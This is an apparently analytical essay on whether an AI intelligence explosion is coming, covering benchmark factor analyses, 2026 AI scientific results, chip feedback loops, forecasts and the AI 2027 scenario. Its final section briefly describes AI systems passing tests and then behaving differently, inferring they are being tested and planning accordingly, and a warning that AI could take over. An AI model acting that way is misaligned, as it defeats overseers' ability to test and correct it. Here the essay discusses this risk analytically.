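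AI developers have far more training data and feedback in some fields than in others. Code and mathematics offer huge amounts of text, and checking an answer takes little time or money. Laboratory work depends on unwritten knowledge, and an experiment can take weeks. Even code is harder to learn from than mathematics. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the best of several answers and found consistently smaller gains for code. The paper attributes this partly to software tests that pass some buggy programs and reject some good ones. If these errors are enough to weaken training, it should be much harder to train models in a field where nobody knows for years whether an idea worked.

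### How much one factor explains

If abilities rise together, a model that is good at one thing should usually be good at others. Researchers test this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. With twelve benchmarks, this average would account for little more than a twelfth of the variation if the benchmarks were unrelated, and all of it if they all measured the same ability perfectly.

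Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analysed the scores of 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) on twelve benchmarks, from academic questions to paid professional work. One component accounts for 79% of the variation in scores. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found an even higher share in a smaller sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) also report a dominant factor. The lowest share comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In people, a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in cognitive test scores.

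| Analysis | Data | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | A dataset called WILD | Almost 70% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |

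The shares aren't strictly comparable, because the analyses use different tests and somewhat different methods. The choice of tests can also change how many factors an analysis finds. *ADELE technical blog* compares one study that found three factors with another that found only one, and argues that a set of tests can reveal the structure of abilities only if it covers all the relevant ones.

Epoch AI's data also has a second, much smaller component that explains some of the remaining variation. Models score high on it if they do well at using computers and carrying out office tasks but badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". The component is only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents at the time. Later Claude models improved at mathematics. Either Anthropic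 put more work into mathematics or general improvements raised it too, and benchmark scores can't show which.

Krakauer reports that the common factor weakened when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Its share on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64%, but the later figure comes from only four models. After he removed the common factor from the scores, competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated, as were school arithmetic and programming. Most of the other pairs were negatively correlated, which Krakauer takes as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. The method itself probably produces much of this negative correlation. When five tests contribute about equally to a factor, removing it forces the average correlation between the remainders to about −0.25, and the average he found is −0.24. The two positive pairs are better evidence that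 some abilities are more closely linked than others.

### Why correlation doesn't prove a common cause

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between AI benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, but warns that wide date ranges inflate such figures. Later models beat earlier ones at almost everything, so any two benchmarks that cover several years of models will rank them similarly, even if the skills they test don't contribute to each other.

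Researchers can remove the average improvement over time, which is like comparing children of the same age. Krakauer's common factor then explains 77% of the variation, down from 90%. Zhu's, on a slightly different measure, falls from 74.5% to 59.6%, though his sample is so small that the true change could be anything from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Improvement over time therefore doesn't explain most of the correlation. But two models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size and budget, and a company that spends more on training probably buys better data for every subject.

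Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which models' scores on different tasks would rise together in much the same way. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all the work required. Companies now spend heavily on training data and practice environments for particular industries. Epoch AI sees this as evidence for the contingent world, although training on such data could still generalise well.

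Abilities could rise together whether or not they have anything in common. If each one takes separate work, automated researchers could do that work for many abilities at once, because their labour would be cheap. For example, they could write practice problems for accounting, build simulated offices and grade the results. Such work would be much harder in fields whose training data have to come from laboratories.

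### Training one ability and measuring others

Researchers can test for shared causes more directly with experiments than with correlations. They train a model on one subject, keep everything else about the model the same, and see whether it improves at another subject.

In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train one base model in several ways. Training on mathematics, with almost no programming questions, raised its score on a coding test from 58.5 to 82.9, and training on ordinary chat raised it to 82.3. Chat training also raised the score on a mathematics test from 71.6 to 79.2, about as much as training on mathematics did. The model made fewer reasoning errors after each kind of training, so the gains did not come just from formatting answers correctly.

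Other experiments found that transfer between subjects was more uneven. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), researchers trained a model with four billion weights on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Its mathematics score rose by about 20 percentage points whichever subject they used. Its science score rose less readily after training on other subjects, and its logic and puzzle scores barely moved without training on logic or puzzles themselves. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measures transfer by the highest accuracy researchers could guarantee mathematically. Training on mathematics raised this guarantee in every other subject, by as much as 25.9 points. Training on database queries lowered it for mathematics by 4 points, and no other subject helped much with database queries.

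Working habits, rather than knowledge, may carry over from one kind of task to another. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), researchers trained the model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks and tested it on six other benchmarks. One of these involves building software for several hours, longer than any task in the model's training. The researchers concluded that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and had learned "a way of finishing work".

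This would explain why transfer is strong between subjects that a model has already read a great deal about, since better habits let it use what it knows. Those habits would help less where the necessary facts are missing from its training data or nobody has discovered them yet. These experiments are the best evidence of a shared cause, but they involve single rounds of training, mostly on subjects where answers can be checked automatically. They don't show how much AI would improve at chemistry after a year of automated AI research.

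### Scientific results in 2026

AI produced major results in several sciences in the second half of 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one in which two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. On 21 November, two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof.

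An earlier attempt involved much less guidance. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to work on the hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. When he asked again, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half and found a better bound on the zeros of the zeta function, the subject of the hypothesis. Sumner mostly sent messages of encouragement.

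Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that in October an internal Claude model found a new algorithm for 3-SAT with no human input. A 3-SAT problem asks whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves up to three variables. Trying all combinations takes 2^n steps. Since 1999, computer scientists had widely assumed that even the best method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. The new algorithm disproves this, because its exponent grows more slowly than n.

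OpenAI announced its own disproof at almost the same time. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does better than trying every combination only on problems far too large to fit in any computer's memory. The result transforms a branch of theory but does not make any real program faster.

In July, Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that are meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For a 128-bit key, for example, that would cut the work of breaking it from 2^128 steps to 2^64. The model also found an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption standard of its type. Neither attack affects systems now in use. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*,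 each attack cost about $100,000 in computing, and people mostly managed the project, wrote simple prompts and checked the results. Willison (2026) quotes some of the prompts, including a complaint that models tend to assume a problem is impossible and don't try.

These results are strong evidence that ability in mathematics, theoretical computer science and cryptography has risen together. They are weaker evidence about science in general, because all three fields need only computation and their results are relatively easy to check. People also chose most of the targets and sometimes had to keep the model from stopping too early.

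AI abilities were still very uneven in the month of the Riemann proof. Models could not yet design evaluations that METR found useful, although designing evaluations is an ordinary part of AI research. AI may therefore become superhuman in parts of science before it does in AI research, the reverse of the order that many accounts of an intelligence explosion assume.

Biology provides a test outside pure computation. In November, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, a task that usually requires specialised biology models. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests, according to a news report in *Nature*, though specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. That success rate can be useful because a laboratory that tests 20 designs has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds, if each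 design's chance is independent. But the laboratory still has to make and test those proteins, and one that binds would need much more work to become a safe medicine.

### Fields that need the physical world

A mathematician with a proof checker can test an idea in minutes, but a drug developer may need years of trials to learn whether a medicine is safe and effective, partly because some side effects take years to appear. Amdahl's law applies here too, with natural processes rather than people as the bottleneck. If a new drug takes two years of thinking and design and eight years of experiments and trials, an AI that did the thinking and design instantly would cut the total from ten years to eight.

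However, AI could reduce the number of experiments a field needs. If one drug in ten passes its trials and better predictions raise that to five in ten, the same number of trials produces five times as many drugs, even though each drug still takes eight years to test. Simulations can also replace some experiments. Yudkowsky recalls that before DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted how proteins fold, critics doubted that even a superintelligence could do so without enormous computers. He concludes that a sufficiently capable AI could design working molecular machines with little laboratory work.

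The protein results count somewhat against that conclusion for current models, since about nine designs in ten failed to bind. AlphaFold 2 also learned from about 170,000 protein structures that people had spent decades measuring. A field without such data would have to collect it first. Automated laboratories could speed this up by running many experiments at once, but somebody would have to build them, and cells would still take time to grow.

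If faster AI research sped up other fields too, it would probably do so at different times. Mathematics, software and theoretical physics could advance almost as fast as AI itself. Progress in chemistry and materials science would depend on how quickly laboratories could make and test samples. Medicine would have to wait for clinical trials, and heavy industry for construction. Similar delays would affect AI, because it runs on chips that factories have to make.

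### Feedback through chips

In 2025, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill described three feedback loops through which AI could increase the total amount of AI work.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | Experiments and training runs |
| Chip technology | Computing power per chip | Designing and manufacturing new chips |
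| Chip production | Number of chips | Building factories and their equipment |

Besides a software intelligence explosion, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider one driven by software and chip technology together and a "full-stack" explosion driven by all three loops. The broader explosions would start more slowly, but they could happen even if software progress faded.

The loops reinforce one another because their gains multiply. If software efficiency, chip performance and the number of chips each double, a company can run eight times as many automated researchers. Suppose each doubling of research effort brings only 0.6 doublings of software efficiency. The software loop alone would then fade. But if the same increase in effort also brings 0.6 doublings of chip performance, the two together provide 1.2 doublings of AI labour. That is above the threshold of 1, so progress can accelerate,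 though only as fast as manufacturers can replace old chips.

Past returns to chip research look high. Research effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That is about five doublings of transistor count for each doubling of effort. But transistors are now much closer to the size of atoms, and the historical effort included expensive equipment and physical tests as well as engineers' thinking. Automating the engineers could multiply the thinking without adding equipment. The argument about scarce compute in software research therefore applies here too, with test factories as the scarce resource.

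Chip production depends least on new ideas and most on physical work. AI could plan factories, operate robots and find ways to get more chips from existing machines. A full-stack explosion would also need enough robots, power plants and raw materials to keep expanding, so it would change many industries before reaching top speed.

### Progress in physical technology as a yardstick

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes judging an intelligence explosion by its effects on physical technology. Her baseline is the average pace of progress over the past 20 years or so in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that AI can do all the intellectual work in these fields by 2028, and asks how many years' worth of progress at the baseline pace the fields would make in each calendar year.

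On the "fast takeoff" view, AI first improves itself through software alone for some months, while physical technology changes little. Within months, weeks or even days, the resulting superintelligence then produces technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the "slow takeoff" view, self-improvement also needs automated factories and chip production, so physical technology speeds up before AI can do all of a scientist's work. The world would still become unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the risk expect neither, and think automated science would make progress modestly faster or merely stop it from slowing down as ideas get harder to find.

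Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. A century of progress in four years would be 25 on Cotra's measure. To reach that in fields that depend on experiments, AI would have to make each experiment far more informative, run far more of them at once, or both. Nobody has shown that AI can do either on the necessary scale.

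The scientific results of 2026 barely count by this measure. A proof about prime numbers doesn't improve batteries, and the protein designs are at an early stage. This is only weak evidence against a fast takeoff, which would begin in software and leave physical technology almost unchanged until late. In a slow takeoff, progress in robotics, chip-making and construction should speed up earlier, while people still do part of the research.

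## Forecasts, surveys and scenarios

AI research has not yet been fully automated, so any probability or date for what would follow has to rely on judgement. People can weigh evidence that no single model combines, such as test results, staff reports and the history of other technologies. But their answers also depend on how a question is worded, who agrees to answer it and which recent trend respondents have in mind.

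Even the people who run forecasting surveys can misread the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, asked panellists what share of the panel would later judge AI progress to have been rapid. The institute's post *Introducing LEAP* originally presented the answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But a panellist who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to judge it rapid. The institute corrected the post and its report after readers pointed out the error.

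### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey question about an intelligence explosion dates from 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) repeated it in 2022 and 2023, as reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents imagine that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, then rate how likely an argument is to be broadly correct. The argument is that once AI does nearly all research and development, it will speed up the development of technology, including AI itself, and that within five years this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster".

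The median answer was "41–60%" all three times. Only 299 of the 2,778 researchers who took part in 2023 answered this question, because AI Impacts, which ran the survey, gave each participant just one of three questions on the subject.

Respondents in 2016 disagreed more than a median in the middle suggests. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 26% of them put the chance at 20% or less, 24% at 21–40%, 21% at 41–60%, 17% at 61–80% and 12% above 80%. The word "could" makes the argument easier to accept, but a tenfold acceleration of all technology is a much stronger claim than a tenfold acceleration of AI research.

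When Grace and colleagues asked about timing, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. Those medians did not change between 2016 and 2023, even though the year by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

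The dates depend heavily on how the question was asked. Respondents who named the year by which the chance of human-level AI would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave the chance for particular years implied 34 years. The date was 2047 when the question was about automating every task and 2116 when it was about automating every occupation, although the two milestones are nearly the same. Only 15% of the invited researchers took part.

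*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews, usually because of technical limits. Eleven participants mentioned scarce compute. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected having ideas to be harder to automate.

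Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. Company researchers pointed to the fast progress they had seen and to past objections that had proved wrong. Sceptics replied that companies want to impress investors. Participants also noted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, so part of the divide existed before anyone saw internal data. The sample is not representative, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and the interviewers chose some of them for having published on the subject.

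Several participants proposed AI that could work on 40-hour tasks as a milestone, and one suggested looking for a tenfold uplift to AI researchers. By late 2026, reports about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models suggested that AI had already reached both milestones. People still directed the research at both companies, so the milestones were poor markers of full automation.

In a newer survey about what researchers want to happen, more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Respondents could hold that view while thinking an intelligence explosion unlikely, if they expected its consequences to be bad enough.

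### Forecasting a threefold acceleration

For *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute put a more precise question to eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and to ten "superforecasters". Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on world events.

The question concerned effective compute, which combines the size of training runs and the efficiency of algorithms in one number. If a new model is trained with twice the compute of an old one and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018, a threefold acceleration.

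The experts' median probability of a threefold acceleration was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, to 20.5%. Assuming that AI had beaten people on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench changed the forecasts little, because many participants already expected that by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. This fits Davidson and Houlden's simulation, which starts from full automation and produces at least a threefold acceleration in 57% of runs.

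The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. They gave probabilities for four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' all below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts mostly took such an acceleration to mean that AI had reached general human ability, while many superforecasters thought that physical obstacles and human intervention would prevent extreme effects.

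With only 18 participants, one or two people can shift a median considerably. Only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science. METR later found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, which doesn't yet meet the definition but makes the 8% estimate look low. The question stays open until the end of 2028, and a very fast final year could make up for a slower one before it.

### *AI 2027*

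A scenario shows how separate forecasts would fit together. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows a fictional company whose AI systems take over its programming and then its research. In the scenario, the company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027.

The forecast published with the scenario assigns each milestone a speed-up in software progress, compared with human researchers working without AI.

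| Milestone | Assumed speed-up | Time to make a year's software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: as good as the company's best engineer, but much faster and cheaper | 5× | 73 days |
| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all AI research | 25× | 15 days |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: far better than the best human researcher | 250× | 35 hours |
| Superintelligence: far better than the best people at every intellectual task | 2,000× | 4 hours |

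The first two figures are ambitious but can be compared with data on uplift. The last two are guesses about systems unlike any that exist. They also conflict with Ord's point about generation time, because no company can train a large model in four hours.

The AI 2027 scenario has the advantage that its predictions can be proved wrong. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

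AI was speeding up research less than Lifland and Kokotajlo had predicted, and this was the prediction most relevant to an intelligence explosion. They had overestimated the speedup in early 2025, and by the end of that year it was only about as large as they had originally thought it was at the start of the scenario.

### From 2029 to 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts three times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The date moved because Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long AI's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated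 coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The second change was a judgement, since no test shows what horizon is enough.

Partly for this reason, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, switched to a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that uplift minus one, which is zero when AI doesn't help, doubles at regular intervals. If uplift started at 2 and this quantity doubled every six months, uplift would reach 3 after six months and 5 after a year. Their forecast dates hardly changed that August.

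Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's estimates imply AI has made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level the *AI 2027* scenario reaches five months later. By 10 November, when the update appeared, all of the group's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

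The speed-ups in the scenario's milestones cover only software progress, so the 1.7 can't be compared with them directly. If software supplies half of all progress, an overall speed-up of 1.7 means a software speed-up of 2.4, which is less than half of what *AI 2027* assumes for a superhuman coder.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

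| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

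The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because all of them extend recent trends and most of their data come from one company. The February date deserves the least trust. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of the full model. Selecting the few runs that match assumes that the model is sound and something unlikely happened, when the mismatch is a reason to doubt the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

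The size of the surprise also depends on METR's central estimate. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were only 1.3 times its earlier rate. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's prediction of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. METR's central estimate suggests that forecasters who expected a small speed-up were wrong, but it is uncertain enough that they may have been right.

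### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra infers an even shorter timeline from the same assessment, though she calls it a naive extrapolation.

1. Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.
2. AI is responsible for most of the increase.
3. Compute also limits progress, so AI must be multiplying the researchers' useful labour by much more than two, perhaps by ten.
4. Better models will multiply it further, which will bring the next models sooner.
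5. If this continues, superintelligence arrives within a year.

To explain the third step, Cotra compares Anthropic to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. This is a much bigger advantage than having ten times as many staff, because a team of ten doesn't do ten times as much valuable work as one person. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

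The first step has the most published evidence. METR's reasons for the second are redacted, and the third depends on a simple growth model. The fourth is the weakest, because the conclusion depends entirely on how fast the acceleration compounds, and nobody has measured that. Suppose progress is measured at twice its old rate. If it stays there, the next 12 months bring two years of progress at the old rate. If the pace instead doubles every four months, they bring almost five years, and if it doubles every two months, they bring 21 years.

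Even the last of them would not guarantee superintelligence. Anthropic's index measures well-specified tasks, so many years' worth of progress on it might leave AI weak at work that is hard to score. Cotra's extrapolation is best read as the consequence of one assumption. It implies much faster progress than the timeline she gave in April 2026, when she expected several years to pass before AI did better research without people than with them.

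Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, also expects very rapid progress soon. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he said in November 2026 that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and security are in a much better state. Christiano has not always expected an abrupt explosion. In 2018, he argued that AI would transform the economy over several years and not in one sudden leap. His warning is not a forecast of the most likely date for superintelligence, because it concerns what might happen and because a takeover requires AI systems to seek control as well as to be capable of gaining it.

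Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. He also asks why so many people changed their minds only after METR's report, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months. His criticism is fair, because a well-informed forecaster should not revise a forecast by years over one new estimate with a range of 1.3 to 3.

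### Why some expect no explosion

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the simplest sceptical argument, that sixty years of effort and hundreds of billions of dollars have not produced an intelligence explosion. It adds that AI performance has followed smooth, predictable trends as compute and data have grown. Both points were true in December 2025, but they are weak evidence about the future. The theory predicts an explosion only once AI does most of the research, and AI was nowhere near that for almost all of those sixty years. The smooth trends measure how much models improve with more compute and data, not how quickly AI could improve the algorithms.

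Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, makes a stronger case because he grants that AI already helps to improve itself. He asks whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would lead to runaway progress, and estimates that the feedback loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that large increases in measures such as lines of code produce much smaller gains in results, and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology.

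Naam, writing in late September 2026, saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment, published less than six weeks later, is strong evidence that progress has sped up, at least at Anthropic. It doesn't refute the claim about the loop, because the pace of progress could double once and then hold steady. The multiple of 5 to 10 is less secure. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the loop had been too weak to sustain itself, but their rough figures imply a shortfall of less than a factor of two. Naam says he could be wrong and asks for better data.

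In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection, arguing that new AI methods affect the world only after people turn them into products and organisations learn to use them. Electric motors took about forty years to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Hospitals, courts and airlines have good reason to change slowly, since their mistakes can kill people or ruin lives. Much useful knowledge also has to come from real-world experiments, which may take years or need permission. On this view, even a very capable AI would take decades to spread through the economy.

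Evidence from outside the AI companies supports much of this. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools raised the number of software releases far less than the amount of code. Todd, reviewing the record of AI forecasts in October 2026, notes that AI has so far had no large effect on total output or employment, as most forecasters expected. But AI has spread somewhat faster than they predicted. Most expected people to use it for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

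The argument from slow diffusion has much less force inside an AI company. The developers of a new model can use it at once, need no regulator's permission to run most experiments, and have a strong reason to reorganise their work around it. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads has risen steeply, which shows how fast adoption can be. Slow diffusion makes a sudden transformation of the economy less likely, but it would not stop AI from speeding up AI research, so an intelligence explosion could be well under way before most people noticed it in their own jobs.

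### How past forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what the leaders expected within 6 months usually took 6 to 18.

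The table combines some of Todd's cases with others from the Forecasting Research Institute and the AI Futures Project.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
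| Score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | 14% (median expert, late 2025) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
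| Score on SWE-bench Verified, at the end of 2025 | 88% (forecasters in a 2025 survey) | 81% |

Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. The Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, was solved in November 2026.

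Todd attributes his forecasting errors to two mistakes. In early 2025, he was unsure whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. On the logarithmic scale he describes, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

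Experts badly misjudged progress on the programming test, but the test was small. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert had expected a score of 33% only by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 has already reached that score. A reader there pointed out that the test had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 needed to solve only five, two more than earlier models had solved between them.

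Forecasters have sometimes overestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses forecasts that were too high, and people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to give higher forecasts. In an earlier competition on the forecasting site Metaculus, participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute and in the number of publications. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found no overall bias in their forecasts.

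A good general forecasting record is also not enough to predict who will be right about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people's 2022 forecasts on 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall.

Todd's results justify giving less weight to superforecasters' predictions of how fast AI abilities will grow, and to surveys in which AI researchers put major milestones decades away. Superforecasters' predictions about catastrophes and energy use shouldn't be dismissed on the same grounds, because those outcomes depend on more than better models. Company leaders deserve more attention than their commercial motives might suggest, but by Todd's rule a system they promise in two years would arrive in two to six years.

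The AI Futures Project deserves credit for publishing precise predictions and grading them. But it overestimated progress on most measures in 2025 and then badly underestimated the acceleration in 2026, so its new dates could be wrong by a year or more in either direction. The forecasts in the table are good evidence that AI may take over AI research sooner than most people expect. Because none of them tests what happens after that, they provide almost no evidence about whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

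## Why the scenario is treated as a catastrophic risk, and the responses

Fast progress in AI could lead to catastrophe because each new model could do more damage than the last, while people would have less time to find out what was wrong with it. Researchers have described several routes from an intelligence explosion to disaster. Each requires a series of failures, so preventing any one of them would block that route.

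### Alignment methods that stop working

Developers try to align a model largely by rewarding good behaviour in training and then testing the result. In their 2022 argument about abilities spreading to new fields, Krakovna and co-authors also claim that alignment methods that worked before will fail while those abilities are spreading, and that people won't manage to intervene. People may not notice in time, or they may notice but find no better method before the system is beyond their control.

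Long-term memory could cause a method to fail without warning. A model that stores what it learns can keep changing after training ends, so it could pass every test at first and behave differently once it had learned enough. A model could also infer that it is an AI being tested and plan accordingly.

Yudkowsky expects such failures because he thinks general ability has a simple core and good behaviour doesn't. If he is right, ability learned in training would carry over to new situations but alignment would not. Nobody has shown that the two differ in this way. In the experiment with Kimi K2.7 Code, working habits seemed to carry over from coding to other tasks, and honest habits might too.

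Krakovna later noted that the danger doesn't depend on an abrupt change. It may be enough that alignment methods work less well on stronger systems and that people don't respond. An intelligence explosion makes it more likely that people won't respond in time. If a problem takes six months to understand, researchers can fix it in the next model when models arrive once a year, but when they arrive every six weeks, four more will have appeared before researchers understand the problem.

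### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

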